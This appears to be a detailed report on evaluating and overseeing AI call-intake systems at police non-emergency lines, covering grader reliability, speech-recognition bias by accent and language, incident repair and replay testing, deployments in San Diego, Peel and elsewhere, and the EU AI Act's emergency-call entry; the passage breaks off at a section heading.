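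Language models have done well as graders in some recent tests. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, compared model graders with human linguists on simulated customer-service calls. Agreement between the models and the linguists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.777 to 0.845 on four measures, about as high as agreement between the linguists. But agreement can be much lower on some criteria than it is overall. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as graders of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas were 0.56 to 0.75, while those for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

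*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and model scores for voice agents in 242 retail and telecom conversations. In the telecom calls, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave the agents roughly four to nine times the average human score for achieving the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors. On two safety measures, the human averages were three to six times the models'. The study compares only averages, so it does not show how often the models and humans agreed on individual calls.

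### When the reviewer repeats the mistake

Kappa on ordinary calls also does not show whether the software can find the intake system's errors. If the speech recogniser misses the words "chest pain" and the review software uses the same transcript, the call will appear harmless.

Suppose that misheard words caused six of the invented centre's 10 missed emergencies, and that review software recognises 90% of emergencies from a correct transcript. With correct transcripts of all 10 calls, the software would miss one emergency on average. If it reads the intake system's transcripts instead, it cannot find the six with misheard words and would still miss 10% of the other four, for an average of 6.4 missed.

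Using the same language model to take calls and review them creates a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A model that does not recognise "my arm feels heavy" as a possible heart attack during a call may also miss it when reviewing the call.

Buying the review software from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n graders with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent graders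 is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which for these three is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with each other. The task was not call review, so the figures may differ for a centre, but three approving scores are clearly weaker evidence than they appear.

Using review software from a different vendor removes a conflict of interest, because a company that grades its own intake system has a commercial reason to find few failures.

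### Making the review more independent

The most direct remedy is for a person to listen to the recording. They can catch words that the speech recogniser missed and hear what the caller heard. Bogavelli and colleagues found that voice agents sometimes say a code or number incorrectly even though the text behind it is right, so the transcript doesn't show the error.

Staff cannot listen to every call, but the centre could run a second, different speech recogniser on all recordings and flag calls where the two transcripts disagree about an address or a sign of danger. It could also use a model that processes the audio directly, since three of the four voice systems in the simulated 911 call recognised the caller's distress when researchers asked about the recording. But *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) reports that a model given only transcripts matched or beat one given the audio on two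 sets of speech-grading tests. A centre should therefore test an audio model on its own calls before paying extra for one.

Independent reviewers should also decide before they see the software's score. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) followed 10 auditors of therapists' notes before and after their screens began to show a model's recommendations. Average pass rates rose by about 2%, but individual changes ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The largest shifts occurred on items where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time. Nobody established the correct answers, so it is unclear whether the auditors improved, but their scores were no longer an independent check on the model.

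Planted failures test the review software most directly, because the centre knows the right answer. Staff can ring the non-emergency line with a staged emergency, but if the intake system transfers the call correctly, there is no error for the review software to find. Staff should therefore also add recordings of staged, wrongly closed calls to the review queue, labelled so that nobody sends an ambulance. They should use audio rather than typed transcripts, and include noisy lines, mumbling callers and a range of accents, because speech recognition may work worse for some callers. If the software flags all 60 planted failures, its miss rate for calls like these could still plausibly be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. The vendor should not see the recordings in advance, and the centre should repeat the test whenever either system changes.

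## Checking whether some callers are served worse

Suppose the invented centre closes 80 calls in Vietnamese each year and mishandles eight of them (10%), for example by giving the caller the number of the wrong office. If it mishandles 0.5% of the other 49,920 closed calls, the overall failure rate is 0.52%. That rate looks fine in a monthly report, even though the system fails Vietnamese speakers 20 times as often as other callers.

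An average can also hide worse service for callers who have a strong accent, stammer, slur their words or are terrified. These callers are harder for a supervisor to find because a call record may show the caller's language but not how they spoke.

### Where in the call the problems arise

For callers with accents, problems often start when software turns speech into text. Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four commercial speech recognisers on recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The speakers include Mexican Americans, whom the study calls ChicanX, and Yakama people, a Native American group in Washington State.

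| Recogniser | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's recogniser made the fewest errors for every group, but its error rate for ChicanX speakers was still nearly twice its rate for Caucasian Americans. A big supplier has not necessarily solved the problem, though West Midlands Police in England seem to have assumed that Amazon had. In the winter of 2023–24 the force ran a two-month trial of Amy101, a call system based on Amazon's Alexa. Silicon UK's *Police Concerned Whether AI System Could Understand ‘Brummie’ Accent* reports that a document for an ethics committee included the question of whether Amy101 could understand people from Birmingham. The police believed that accents would not be a problem for a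 product used around the world.

Some recognisers do much better. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five on non-native English speakers with six first languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese. The best had an error rate of about 5% when people read sentences aloud and 6% when they told a story. But *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a triage system for Caribbean-accented emergency calls, cites an error rate of 89% for a standard model on Jamaican Patois. Training a smaller model on Patois recordings reduced the rate to 30%.

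*TRIDENT* also draws on research into people reverting to dialect under mental strain. If callers do this in an emergency, a speech recogniser that works on someone's everyday English may fail when that person is frightened, and a test with calm volunteers would not reveal the problem.

The word error rate also counts every word equally. A recogniser that gets 95 words in 100 right may still miss the street name or the word "knife". *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech report how often recognisers get names and other key words right.

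Next, the software has to judge when the caller has finished speaking. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on simulated customer-service calls. In one call, the agent said "Hello!" while the customer was still explaining the problem. Software like this may repeatedly cut off someone who stammers or has to stop for breath, although the study did not test that. Accents lowered success rates more than any other condition tested, but the effect varied by supplier. The success rate of xAI's agent fell by 38%, while that of Google's barely fell, so a centre has to test the product it is buying.

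Background speech can cause more failures than an accent. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), another test with simulated customers, AI agents completed 38.7% of tasks in clean audio but 8.6% with a television on, partly because they answered the broadcast. Some set-ups had noise reduction switched off, so a well-configured product might do better.

A caller's manner can also affect whether they reach a person. The agents in that test transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although none of the callers asked for a human and no task required one. A caller who is polite, ashamed or afraid of someone in the next room may be less likely to be transferred, like the crying caller in the simulated 911 test who insisted that nothing was wrong.

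Callers with limited English may not understand the greeting that tells them to dial 911 in an emergency. They may also agree to something they did not understand. The Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes a new system for 101, the UK police's non-emergency number. The system gives callers its interpretation of why they called, which they must accept or reject. This should catch many mishearings, but not when a confused caller says yes. The Home Office also says testing ensured that accents and phrasing do not affect performance. A police force that adopts the system should ask for the error rate for each accent.

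### A translation tool at an Ohio 911 centre

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined software that translates text messages sent to 911 in a city of 900,000 people. A dispatcher reads and answers every message, so the software is not an intake system. Its translations still need to be checked, but nobody at this centre was checking them.

The tool is advertised as supporting 55 languages. In September 2025, two of the researchers visited the centre with two colleagues from a programme for immigrant crime victims. The colleagues texted the system in Arabic and Nepali, using prepared phrases that contained dialect, typing errors, idioms and switches between languages.

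Both testers had trouble using the tool. It was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali tester could not find all the symbols he needed on a Devanagari keyboard. Even someone who could find them would have needed AT&T, the only phone company that carried messages in non-Latin scripts.

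The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data, and no human translators checked the output, either live or afterwards. The supplier's representative said the goal was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether the tool achieved this. Dispatchers saw the original message beside the translation, but they usually could not read the original. The person texting saw neither the translation nor the language the software had detected. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation and the detected language to both the dispatcher and the texter, since the texter is more likely to know enough English to spot a mistake.

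This brief trial covered two languages and produced no error rates, but it shows that a centre can learn a lot from a cheap test. One Nepali speaker with a phone found a problem that would affect most of the local Nepali community.

### Eleven models on one priority scale

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 language models transcripts of imaginary 911 calls. Each model had to choose a police priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that needs specialists).

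The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, with a single detail changed between the two versions in each pair. In five pairs, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and did not mention race in the other. In the last five, a man in one version was replaced by a woman in the other. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 ratings across all models.

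In the six pairs where the caller described violence in progress, the detail hardly mattered, and the average difference was 0.015 of a priority level. The average was 0.207 in the other nine pairs, which described ambiguous situations such as loitering, an abandoned bag and a stranger following someone home. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from these nine pairs, and people are likely to call a non-emergency line about such situations.

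The differences went in both directions. In English, the Muslim cue raised the priority of a bag left in a subway station by 0.385 of a level but lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. When a stranger had followed the caller home, the priority was 0.267 higher for a woman than for a man. If the caller described the stranger as a Black man, the priority fell by 0.220, so a detail about the suspect could delay help for the caller.

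The results also varied by language. The average gender difference was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the average race difference was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. A centre that tested only in English would have found a gender difference about half as large as the one in Mandarin. The results varied more by model, with averages from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

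The researchers compared the two versions within each language, so these figures do not show whether Mandarin speakers get a lower priority than English speakers. The researchers also did not establish which priority was correct. The 30 ratings of each transcript came from only ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases, each used three times at a setting meant to remove randomness. They are therefore closer to 10 independent ratings, and the paper's significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

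The audit and the speech tests covered models, not deployed intake systems. A finished product adds instructions, scripts and transfer rules, which could shrink these differences or create new ones. No centre appears to have published its intake system's failures broken down by language or accent.

### Concerns about Peel's system

Peel, a region next to Toronto, is a demanding place to use such a system. Its residents speak hundreds of languages, according to the Peel Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). In July 2026, Peel Regional Police announced an assistant for the region's non-emergency line, which received more than 273,000 calls in 2025. The assistant comes from Hyper, a Motorola Solutions company whose software works in more than 30 languages.

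Patrick Watson, who studies policing at the University of Toronto, argues in The Pointer's *AI is now screening non-emergency calls to Peel Police* that language models rely on conventional usage, while many callers in Peel may use vernacular terms. He says the real danger is "the false negative, where that call goes off into the ether". Tandeep Sidhu, a sociologist at the University of Manitoba, doubts that the models can reliably interpret newcomers' situations. He also asks whether the system learns from callers' voices without callers understanding that it does. He wants a formal trial and a public account of the safeguards before any wider rollout.

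Peel Regional Police have not answered these two critics directly. In their launch statement, *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*, they promise that callers can ask for a human operator at any time, and that the assistant transfers a call immediately if it detects an emergency, cannot help or does not understand. The automatic transfer protects callers whose words the software cannot make out, but not those whose words it mistakes for a different, plausible request, because nothing then triggers the transfer. The police have also not explained how the system identifies an emergency.

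The board's April 2026 report calls for bias testing, privacy assessments before deployment and annual external audits. Sidhu says these were still proposals when the system went live, and The Pointer reports that the policy was still in draft. In autumn 2025, the board consulted residents on the principle that they should have a say before the police consider or buy a technology, but the police say their partnership with Hyper began in 2024.

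Neither side has offered error rates. With 273,000 calls a year, the police could produce them.

### Comparing failures by group

The supervisor can start with the logs and compare the rates of safety transfers, other transfers, abandoned calls and repeat calls by language. These rates show where to look, but they are ambiguous. A high transfer rate for Punjabi speakers may mean that the system is cautious or that it cannot understand them, and a low rate may hide calls that the system wrongly closed. Reviewers have to listen to calls from each group and count the errors to find out.

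The log's language field can be wrong. If the software mistakes Vietnamese for garbled English, it may log the call as English, and the worst failures are then missing from the Vietnamese figures. Reviewers should also check English-labelled calls in which the software kept asking the caller to repeat something.

The supervisor can also compare interpreter use before and after the launch. At the Ohio centre, call-takers used interpreters for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, although an estimated 6.4% of area residents over the age of five speak English "less than very well". If interpreter use on a non-emergency line falls sharply after the launch, the system may be serving callers who need interpreters in their own language, or those callers may have given up.

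These groups are also small. At the same 0.6% rate, the invented centre would receive 600 calls a year that need an interpreter. If 160 of those are in Vietnamese and the system closes half, that gives the 80 closed calls in the opening example. The centre's random sample of 1,000 closed calls would contain one or two of these 80, and would have an 85% chance of containing none of the eight failures. At three minutes a call, a reviewer could listen to all 80 in four hours, so the centre should review every one. It must then give these calls less weight when it calculates its overall failure rate.

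Even a complete review leaves doubt about how often the system will fail future Vietnamese callers. If reviewers find eight failures in 80 calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 4% and 19%. If they find none, the rate could still be almost 4%, more than seven times the rate for everyone else.

Staged calls avoid the problem of having too few real calls to compare. The centre can use Guey and colleagues' paired design by having bilingual volunteers perform 100 emergency scripts, once in English and once in Vietnamese. Suppose the system treats both versions alike in 86 pairs, transfers only the English version in 12 and transfers only the Vietnamese version in two. If language made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 77 such tests. People who stammer can perform the same scripts for comparison with fluent speakers, and people with strong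 accents for comparison with local speakers.

For real calls, bilingual reviewers should listen to the audio before they read any English translation, because a wrong translation can still read fluently. The recordings may already exist. 10News' *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that the police department in La Mesa, California, which uses Hyper's assistant in several languages, records and transcribes its calls for quality assurance. An Arabic reviewer also needs to know the dialects that local callers speak. Court and colleagues suggest working with community organisations, which know what local people need. In a small community the reviewer may recognise the caller, so the centre should remove names and numbers where it can and let reviewers decline a call.

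### Privacy

To compare groups, the centre has to know which callers belong to each one, and some callers will not want the police to have that information. Participants in Peel's consultations asked whether newcomers and undocumented people would be protected, and some came from families that had experienced state surveillance elsewhere. Software that guessed a caller's ethnicity or disability from their voice would make mistakes and create a sensitive record without the caller's consent.

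The centre can avoid collecting most sensitive data about callers by recording what happened in the call instead of who the caller was. Reviewers can note that the software asked for the address four times, or cut the caller off, without writing down an accent or a diagnosis. The recording already captures the language of the call, and staged calls need no data from the public.

The Peel Police Service Board recommends collecting only the data that a legitimate policing purpose strictly requires. For this review, a centre could keep the language labels out of the dispatch record, restrict who sees them and delete them after counting. It should also combine the counts for the least-used languages in published figures, since a monthly count of two Somali calls might identify the callers. Supervisors still need the separate figures, because a combined rate could hide failures in a single language.

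## Correcting the system after a failure is found

In Halton, a region west of Toronto, a man called the police because another car had hit his parked one. Hyper's intake system told him that he did not need to report the collision because he had not been in the car. Castaldo (2025), in *How Canadian startup Hyper is using AI*, reports that Zakiah Taha, who has taken calls there for 15 years, knew this was wrong. The man owned the car and should have reported the collision, but the system had not asked whether the car was his. Its questions about minor collisions are now more precise.

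The new questions help the next caller with a dented car. Castaldo does not mention whether anyone rang the original caller back or looked for others who had received the same advice. A centre can easily forget to do either once the software works again.

### From the report to the repair

The shift supervisor should deal with the caller before anyone investigates the software. That may mean sending an ambulance or, in the Halton driver's case, phoning him to say he should report the collision after all. The supervisor should also be able to send every call on that subject to call-takers straight away, without asking the vendor, so that the next caller does not get the same answer while staff investigate.

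The quality assurance evaluator then copies the recording, transcript, timings and software version to storage that is exempt from routine deletion. The vendor may hold records that the centre lacks, such as the exact instructions the language model received, so the evaluator should ask for those the same day.

The next step is to find other callers affected by the failure. In Halton, this would mean searching for every collision call since the faulty rule took effect that ended with advice not to report the collision. Searching only for the words of the original call could miss callers who said "dented" or "scraped" instead. If there were 40 calls, the evaluator could listen to them in two hours and give the supervisor a list of people to ring.

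Those calls also help establish the cause of the failure. The evaluator can first compare the recording with the transcript, then trace what the system did with the words.

| Cause | What the evaluator finds | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The transcript differs from the recording | The vendor, or staff if a list of local names would fix it |
| Rule | The transcript is right, but the system skipped a question or followed a wrong instruction | Staff who know the local procedure |
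| Knowledge base (the stored local information) | The system gave an answer that is wrong or out of date | Whoever maintains that information |
| Model | The words, rule and information are right, but the reply ignores them | The vendor |
| Queue | The system started the right transfer, but nobody picked up in time | The centre's managers |

Halton's error was a faulty rule, like the one in Craighead County, and in both places it took someone who knew the local procedure to recognise it. Some failures have two causes. For example, a misheard street name may do harm only because no rule makes the system read the address back. Adding that rule would be quicker than waiting for better speech recognition.

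The centre's operations manager should approve every change, including the vendor's. A small change is easier to test but can miss related cases. If Halton's system now asks whether the caller owns the car, it still needs to handle callers who have borrowed it.

### Replaying past calls

Before a change goes live, staff can play recordings of old calls to the new version and check how it handles them. The set should include the call that failed, the similar calls the search found, and a large number of real emergencies that the old version transferred correctly. It should also include routine calls that the system should still close, since a version that transferred every caller would pass all the other tests.

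If the system failed because it misheard the caller, testers need to replay the original audio, because a corrected transcript would hide the fault. If the new version asks a question that the old one did not, the recording contains no answer, and the caller's later replies no longer match the conversation. Replays are therefore best for checking whether the system starts a transfer when it should. To test a new set of questions, someone has to call the system and act as the caller.

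A language model may mishandle the same call only one time in ten. One replay then has a 10% chance of exposing the fault, ten replays have a 65% chance, and 29 have a 95% chance. Staff could reserve 29 replays for the calls where a failure would be most dangerous.

The vendor may also fix little more than the exact sentence that failed, so staff should test the new version with different wording and speakers, and withhold some of the test calls from the vendor. Someone other than the person who made the change should decide whether it passed. A better average score does not justify releasing the new version if it closes even one call about a real emergency that the old version transferred.

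After the correction is released, staff should listen to every closed call on the affected subject for two weeks. If the fault was in speech recognition or the model, it could affect any subject, so they should listen to all closed calls, as they would after a major update.

### When people should take the calls back

A centre should decide before launch what would make it stop using the system, because in the middle of a failure somebody will argue that the case is isolated. Reasonable triggers would be:

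- a missed emergency whose cause staff cannot identify by the end of the shift, or whose cause could affect calls on any subject;
- a safety transfer that never reaches a person because of a technical fault;
- a staged emergency that the live system closes;
- a loss of recordings or logs, since nobody could then check the calls;
- a new software version that the vendor installed without telling the centre.

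If the fault is in a rule for one subject, call-takers need to take back only the calls on that subject. The shift supervisor should have the authority to switch the system off at any hour. The decision to switch it back on can wait for the director, who should review the replay results first.

Returning all calls to human call-takers has its own dangers. At the invented centre, they would get another 137 calls a day, or about seven hours of talking, and callers with real emergencies would again wait in the ordinary queue. A centre could instead keep the software in partial use. A November 2025 fact sheet from Motorola Solutions describes an agent that can be set to take calls only after they have waited in the call-takers' queue for a set time, or only when the lines are busy. In Winnipeg, according to Castaldo, the police run Hyper for a few hours each day in place of an older phone menu.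 The software could also keep answering every call immediately but transfer all of them, so that a caller who mentions chest pain still moves ahead of one with a parking complaint.

Switching the system off after a failure requires enough people to take the calls. In March 2026 the San Diego County Sheriff's Office had 17 vacancies among 115 dispatcher posts, according to Figueroa. A centre that cuts its staff to match the share of calls the AI deflects may no longer be able to switch the system off.

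### San Diego County's staged launch

The same office has given the most detailed public account of deploying such a system. Police1 reports that it spent six months testing and training Hyper, work that took a substantial part of one full-time employee's time. The software learned common requests, dialects and place names from tens of thousands of recordings from the non-emergency line. Staff also taught it local shorthand such as "IB" for Imperial Beach.

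Capt. Nathan Rowley, who commands the communications centre, had his team try to confuse the system. They sent each inaccuracy they found to the company, which updated the software. Then they fed it recordings from the past few days and corrected what it still got wrong.

When corrections became rare, the office let Hyper answer real callers for five minutes at a time, then ten, and eventually a few hours. Staff watched and could step in or note what needed more work. Hyper then covered the 12 busiest hours of the day, and once it did that well, the office ran it 24 hours a day.

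This is a sensible order. The line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, so a five-minute period brings only about four to six, and staff can follow every one. If the system gives a caller nonsense, few people hear it. But short periods reveal only common faults. If the system missed one emergency in every 10,000 calls, as at the invented centre, it would have to take about 30,000 calls before there was a 95% chance that it had missed at least one. At 1,500 calls a day, that means 20 days of running day and night, and by then nobody is watching every call. Starting with the busiest hours also leaves the night until last, and callers at 3 a.m. may have different problems.

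Police1 does not report what the team found when they tried to confuse Hyper, how many staged emergencies they used, or how rare corrections had to become before they moved on. A centre that copies San Diego should set both numbers in advance. If the system correctly transferred all of 300 varied staged emergencies, for example, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar calls.

The accounts also disagree about how long the work took. Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* reports that the system went live on 6 March 2026 after a year of onboarding and testing. Motorola Solutions says deployment took five weeks, with a pilot in late fall 2025 and round-the-clock service from February. These figures could cover different parts of one project, with five weeks to set up the pilot, six months of testing around it and a year including the preparations.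 Another centre should plan for six months or more. Five weeks may be enough to get the software answering calls, but San Diego's staff were evidently still correcting it long after that.

Rowley admits that the office should have explained Hyper better to deputies and dispatchers, some of whom thought they needed the system's permission to send a deputy. That misunderstanding could undermine the repair process, because people who think the software makes the final decision are unlikely to report its mistakes.

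### Four months in Sparks, one day in Fairfax

In Sparks, Nevada, where dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, police spent a four-month test calling the assistant, Desk Officer, and adjusting the rules based on the results, according to Police1. This kind of test is good at catching errors such as a rule that sends a records request to the wrong department, because the tester knows where the call should go. It is less likely to reveal unexpected problems, because dispatchers who helped write a rule tend to describe a problem in the rule's own terms, whereas San Diego's recordings came from people who had never seen the rules. Sparks has not published the number of test calls or a pass mark.

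Fairfax County, Virginia, ran a much smaller, one-day trial on 19 August 2025, in which its system, ANET, took some non-emergency calls in English and Spanish. The county limited the trial to calls that did not need police, fire crews or an ambulance, such as questions about permits or which department handles a problem. Simple questions and requests for information had made up more than 30% of calls to the county's non-emergency line in 2024. If the results were good, the county would add reports of minor property damage and of thefts that had happened several days earlier in a second phase.

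A one-day test is long enough to show whether callers hang up and whether the texted links work, but far too short to measure missed emergencies. The limited scope also protects callers less than it seems to, because the software must process a caller's request before it can identify the call as out of scope. The county's notice, published the same day, gives no results. San Diego was cautious in making each expansion depend on the previous test, and it expanded in steps of minutes and hours.

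### What San Diego's figures count

El Cajon and La Mesa, two cities in San Diego County, adopted Hyper after the sheriff did. In the opinion article *Why do machines answer when you call police for help*, Myers (2026) calls the three agencies' decision "a public-safety failure in the making". The published figures for the sheriff's system are not enough to determine whether he is right, partly because they differ so widely.

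Motorola Solutions' figure for the deflection rate is 71%, and Figueroa's is almost 20%. A later Police1 article, based on an interview with Rowley, describes Hyper as "answering up to 20%" of non-emergency calls. The first check is whether these figures are for the same software.

The sheriff's Hyper system and Motorola's Non-Emergency Call Agent are almost certainly the same product. The sheriff's launch statement named Hyper, and Motorola Solutions (2026) announced on 9 April that it had bought the company, quoting the sheriff's chief information officer praising Hyper's technology. In June, Motorola Solutions (2026) described its Non-Emergency Call Agent as "powered by its recent Hyper acquisition". The city of Scottsdale, Arizona, calls the product "Motorola HYPER" in *Scottsdale police to launch AI-assisted system for non-emergency calls*. Motorola was already selling a Non-Emergency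 Call Agent in November 2025, before it owned Hyper, but that was an older design with yes/no prompts, and nothing suggests that the sheriff's office ran it alongside Hyper.

The figures probably cover different periods. Figueroa's covers one week in March, while Police1's article and Motorola's page are undated. Motorola attributes its 71% to repeated adjustment of the system, so that figure may well describe a later month, which would mean the rate more than tripled.

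The definitions probably differ too. The sheriff's office counts all calls diverted from 911 dispatchers, including those that Hyper passes to another person, such as someone in the licensing office. It is also training a team of 10 to take non-emergency calls from home, and expects nearly half of calls to avoid 911 dispatchers once the team starts. The rate would then more than double even if the software closed no additional calls. Motorola does not define deflection, but if it counts calls sent to the home-based team, 71% is less surprising.

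Motorola's totals suggest another explanation. Its page gives the office's volume as about 350,000 non-emergency calls a year in one place and 250,000 in another, and the second figure is 71.4% of the first. This may be a coincidence, but the 250,000 could be a mislabeled figure for deflected calls. If so, it would have to be a projection, because the system had been running for only a few months.

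The difference matters to anyone planning shifts, because dispatchers would still handle 320,000 calls if 20% of 400,000 avoided them, but only about 100,000 if 71% of 350,000 did. Hyper's general claims do not help to choose between the two figures, because they are maximums and do not describe any particular customer. Castaldo relays a company figure of up to 65% "in some cases", and BetaKit's *Motorola acquires AI-based 911 call screening startup Hyper* relays one of up to 75%. For now, about 20% is the safer number because it comes from the agency and at least one version of it is dated.

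### When tuning hides harm

Motorola says San Diego reached 71% by having staff look for types of call that the system transfers unnecessarily, write procedures so that it can handle them, and check the effect in live data. Through this process, Jeff Hebert, the office's communications coordinator, learned that questions about the jail were among the most common calls. A 911 dispatcher has little reason to handle questions about matters such as visiting hours.

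Staff look only for transfers to remove, so each round moves calls from people to the system. Removing transfers also weakens a safeguard. According to 10News' *Artificial Intelligence answering non-emergency sheriff's calls*, Hyper must transfer any request that falls outside its trained procedures. Once it has a procedure for jail questions, a mother who asks about her son in jail no longer reaches a person by default. If she adds that he has talked about killing himself, whether she reaches a person depends on the system recognising the danger.

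There is still a good case for fewer transfers. Rowley told Government Technology that dispatchers who are not on non-emergency calls can answer 911 sooner, and that even three or four seconds would be a gain. Police1 reports that waits on the non-emergency line have halved and that 911 answer times are shorter, though it gives no figures for 911. Call-takers who get two false alarms for every real emergency may also begin to treat every transfer as routine.

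Suppose the hypothetical centre tunes its system and halves its safety transfers. The 3,000 calls that no longer reach a call-taker all become closed calls.

| Measure (invented centre, per year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety transfers | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of safety transfers that are real emergencies | 33% | 65% |
| Closed calls | 50,000 | 53,000 |
| Deflection rate | 50% | 53% |
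| Missed emergencies | 10 | 40 |
| Share of emergencies that the system catches | 99.5% | 98% |

A dashboard would show the first four rows, which all look like progress. Call-takers would also think the system had improved, since they get about eight fewer needless transfers a day. Somebody would have to look for missed emergencies to find the figures in the last two rows.

The change saves 150 hours of call-taker time a year, about 25 minutes a day, but causes 30 more missed emergencies. The time saved does not justify that harm, and the centre could save more without changing the danger triggers. Its 44,000 other transfers take 2,200 hours. If staff could automate a tenth of those, mostly records requests and wrong numbers, they would save 220 hours. The centre should keep the danger triggers out of routine tuning, including the limits for silence, call length and repeat callers that Motorola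 Solutions lists among its agent's safety nets. Whoever approves a change to them should not have a deflection target to meet.

The harm would be hard to detect with the usual checks. Real emergencies among the safety transfers would fall from about 38.3 a week to 37.7, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A 2% random sample of closed calls would have about a 45% chance of containing none of the 40 missed emergencies.

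A replay test would do much better, and it could reveal the fault before any caller was harmed. The centre has recordings of the 1,990 emergencies that the old version transferred last year, and the new version would fail to transfer 30 of them. If staff replayed 100 randomly chosen recordings through the new version, they would have a 79% chance of including at least one of the 30. Replaying 200 would raise the chance to 96%.

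After release, the most useful calls to review are those that the old version would have transferred but the new one closed. The vendor can list these calls if it can run the old rules in the background. There would be about 58 a week, which would take three hours to listen to, and one in 100 would be a missed emergency. Reviewers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missed emergency within four weeks.

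The centre can then report each gain beside the figure that would get worse if the gain came from serving callers less well. It should report the deflection rate beside the share of reviewed closed calls that staff judged wrongly closed. It should report a fall in safety transfers beside the share of past emergencies that the current version still transfers when the calls are replayed, and a shorter average wait beside the longest wait after a safety transfer. If the second figure in a pair gets worse, the operations manager should restore the previous version while staff find out why.

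Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022) requires the police to propose indicators for AI that they rate as moderate or high risk. The indicators must show whether the technology meets its goal and whether it has unintended consequences, and the police must monitor them for 12 or 24 months after full deployment. The policy also bans AI that could endanger life by slowing a human operator's reaction, which arguably covers an intake system that keeps asking questions after a caller mentions a knife. But Toronto Police Service's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the city's Hyper system as low risk, so the police have to tell the board about it and explain the rating, but do not have to propose indicators.

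## Standards, laws and contracts

Toronto's police rated their own intake system as low risk, which exempted them from a duty to monitor its effects. The European Union's AI Act gives users less discretion over the rating because it lists the high-risk uses itself. It places duties for those uses on the provider (the company that supplies the software) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The United States has no such national law for emergency communications centres, so an American supervisor's power to check a system comes mostly from the contract with the provider.

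### Europe's entry on emergency calls

Point 5(d) of the act's Annex III covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers systems that dispatch police, fire crews or ambulances, decide which incidents those services attend first, or sort emergency patients by urgency.

A system can fall under this entry even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe software that assesses queued calls and alerts a call-taker if one seems life-threatening. The Commission considers this software high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords falls outside the entry because it does not evaluate the call.

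The draft's examples for this entry don't include a non-emergency line. A vendor could argue that the entry doesn't cover its system because the system is intended for parking complaints and lost dogs. The draft's definition of an emergency communication gives that argument some support. The definition comes from EU telecoms law, under which a person contacts a centre "with the goal to request and receive emergency relief", and someone complaining about a party doesn't have that goal.

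But that definition depends on what the caller wants and who answers, and does not mention the number dialled. A man who rings the non-emergency line about chest pain is asking for emergency relief. An intake system that checks every call for danger and moves him ahead of less urgent callers does much the same job as the queue software in the draft. Under the act, a system's purpose also depends partly on the provider's instructions and advertising, and vendors advertise that their systems detect emergencies. Such a system therefore probably falls under the entry.

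It is less clear whether a system like Arlington's storm workflow is high-risk, because it asks whether the caller is ringing about a storm and doesn't check for danger. This gives vendors an incentive to remove danger checks, which might take a product out of the high-risk category while making it less safe. The final guidelines could remove that incentive by covering any system that can end a call to an emergency centre without a person's involvement. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be law, but the authorities that enforce the act will use them as a starting point.

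The act also exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The draft's examples include software that interprets wildfire data before human analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. A centre might claim this exemption if a dispatcher reads every report the system produces. The exemption would be hard to claim for calls that the system closes and nobody checks, because the system is then not preparing a decision for a person.

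### What a European centre would have to do

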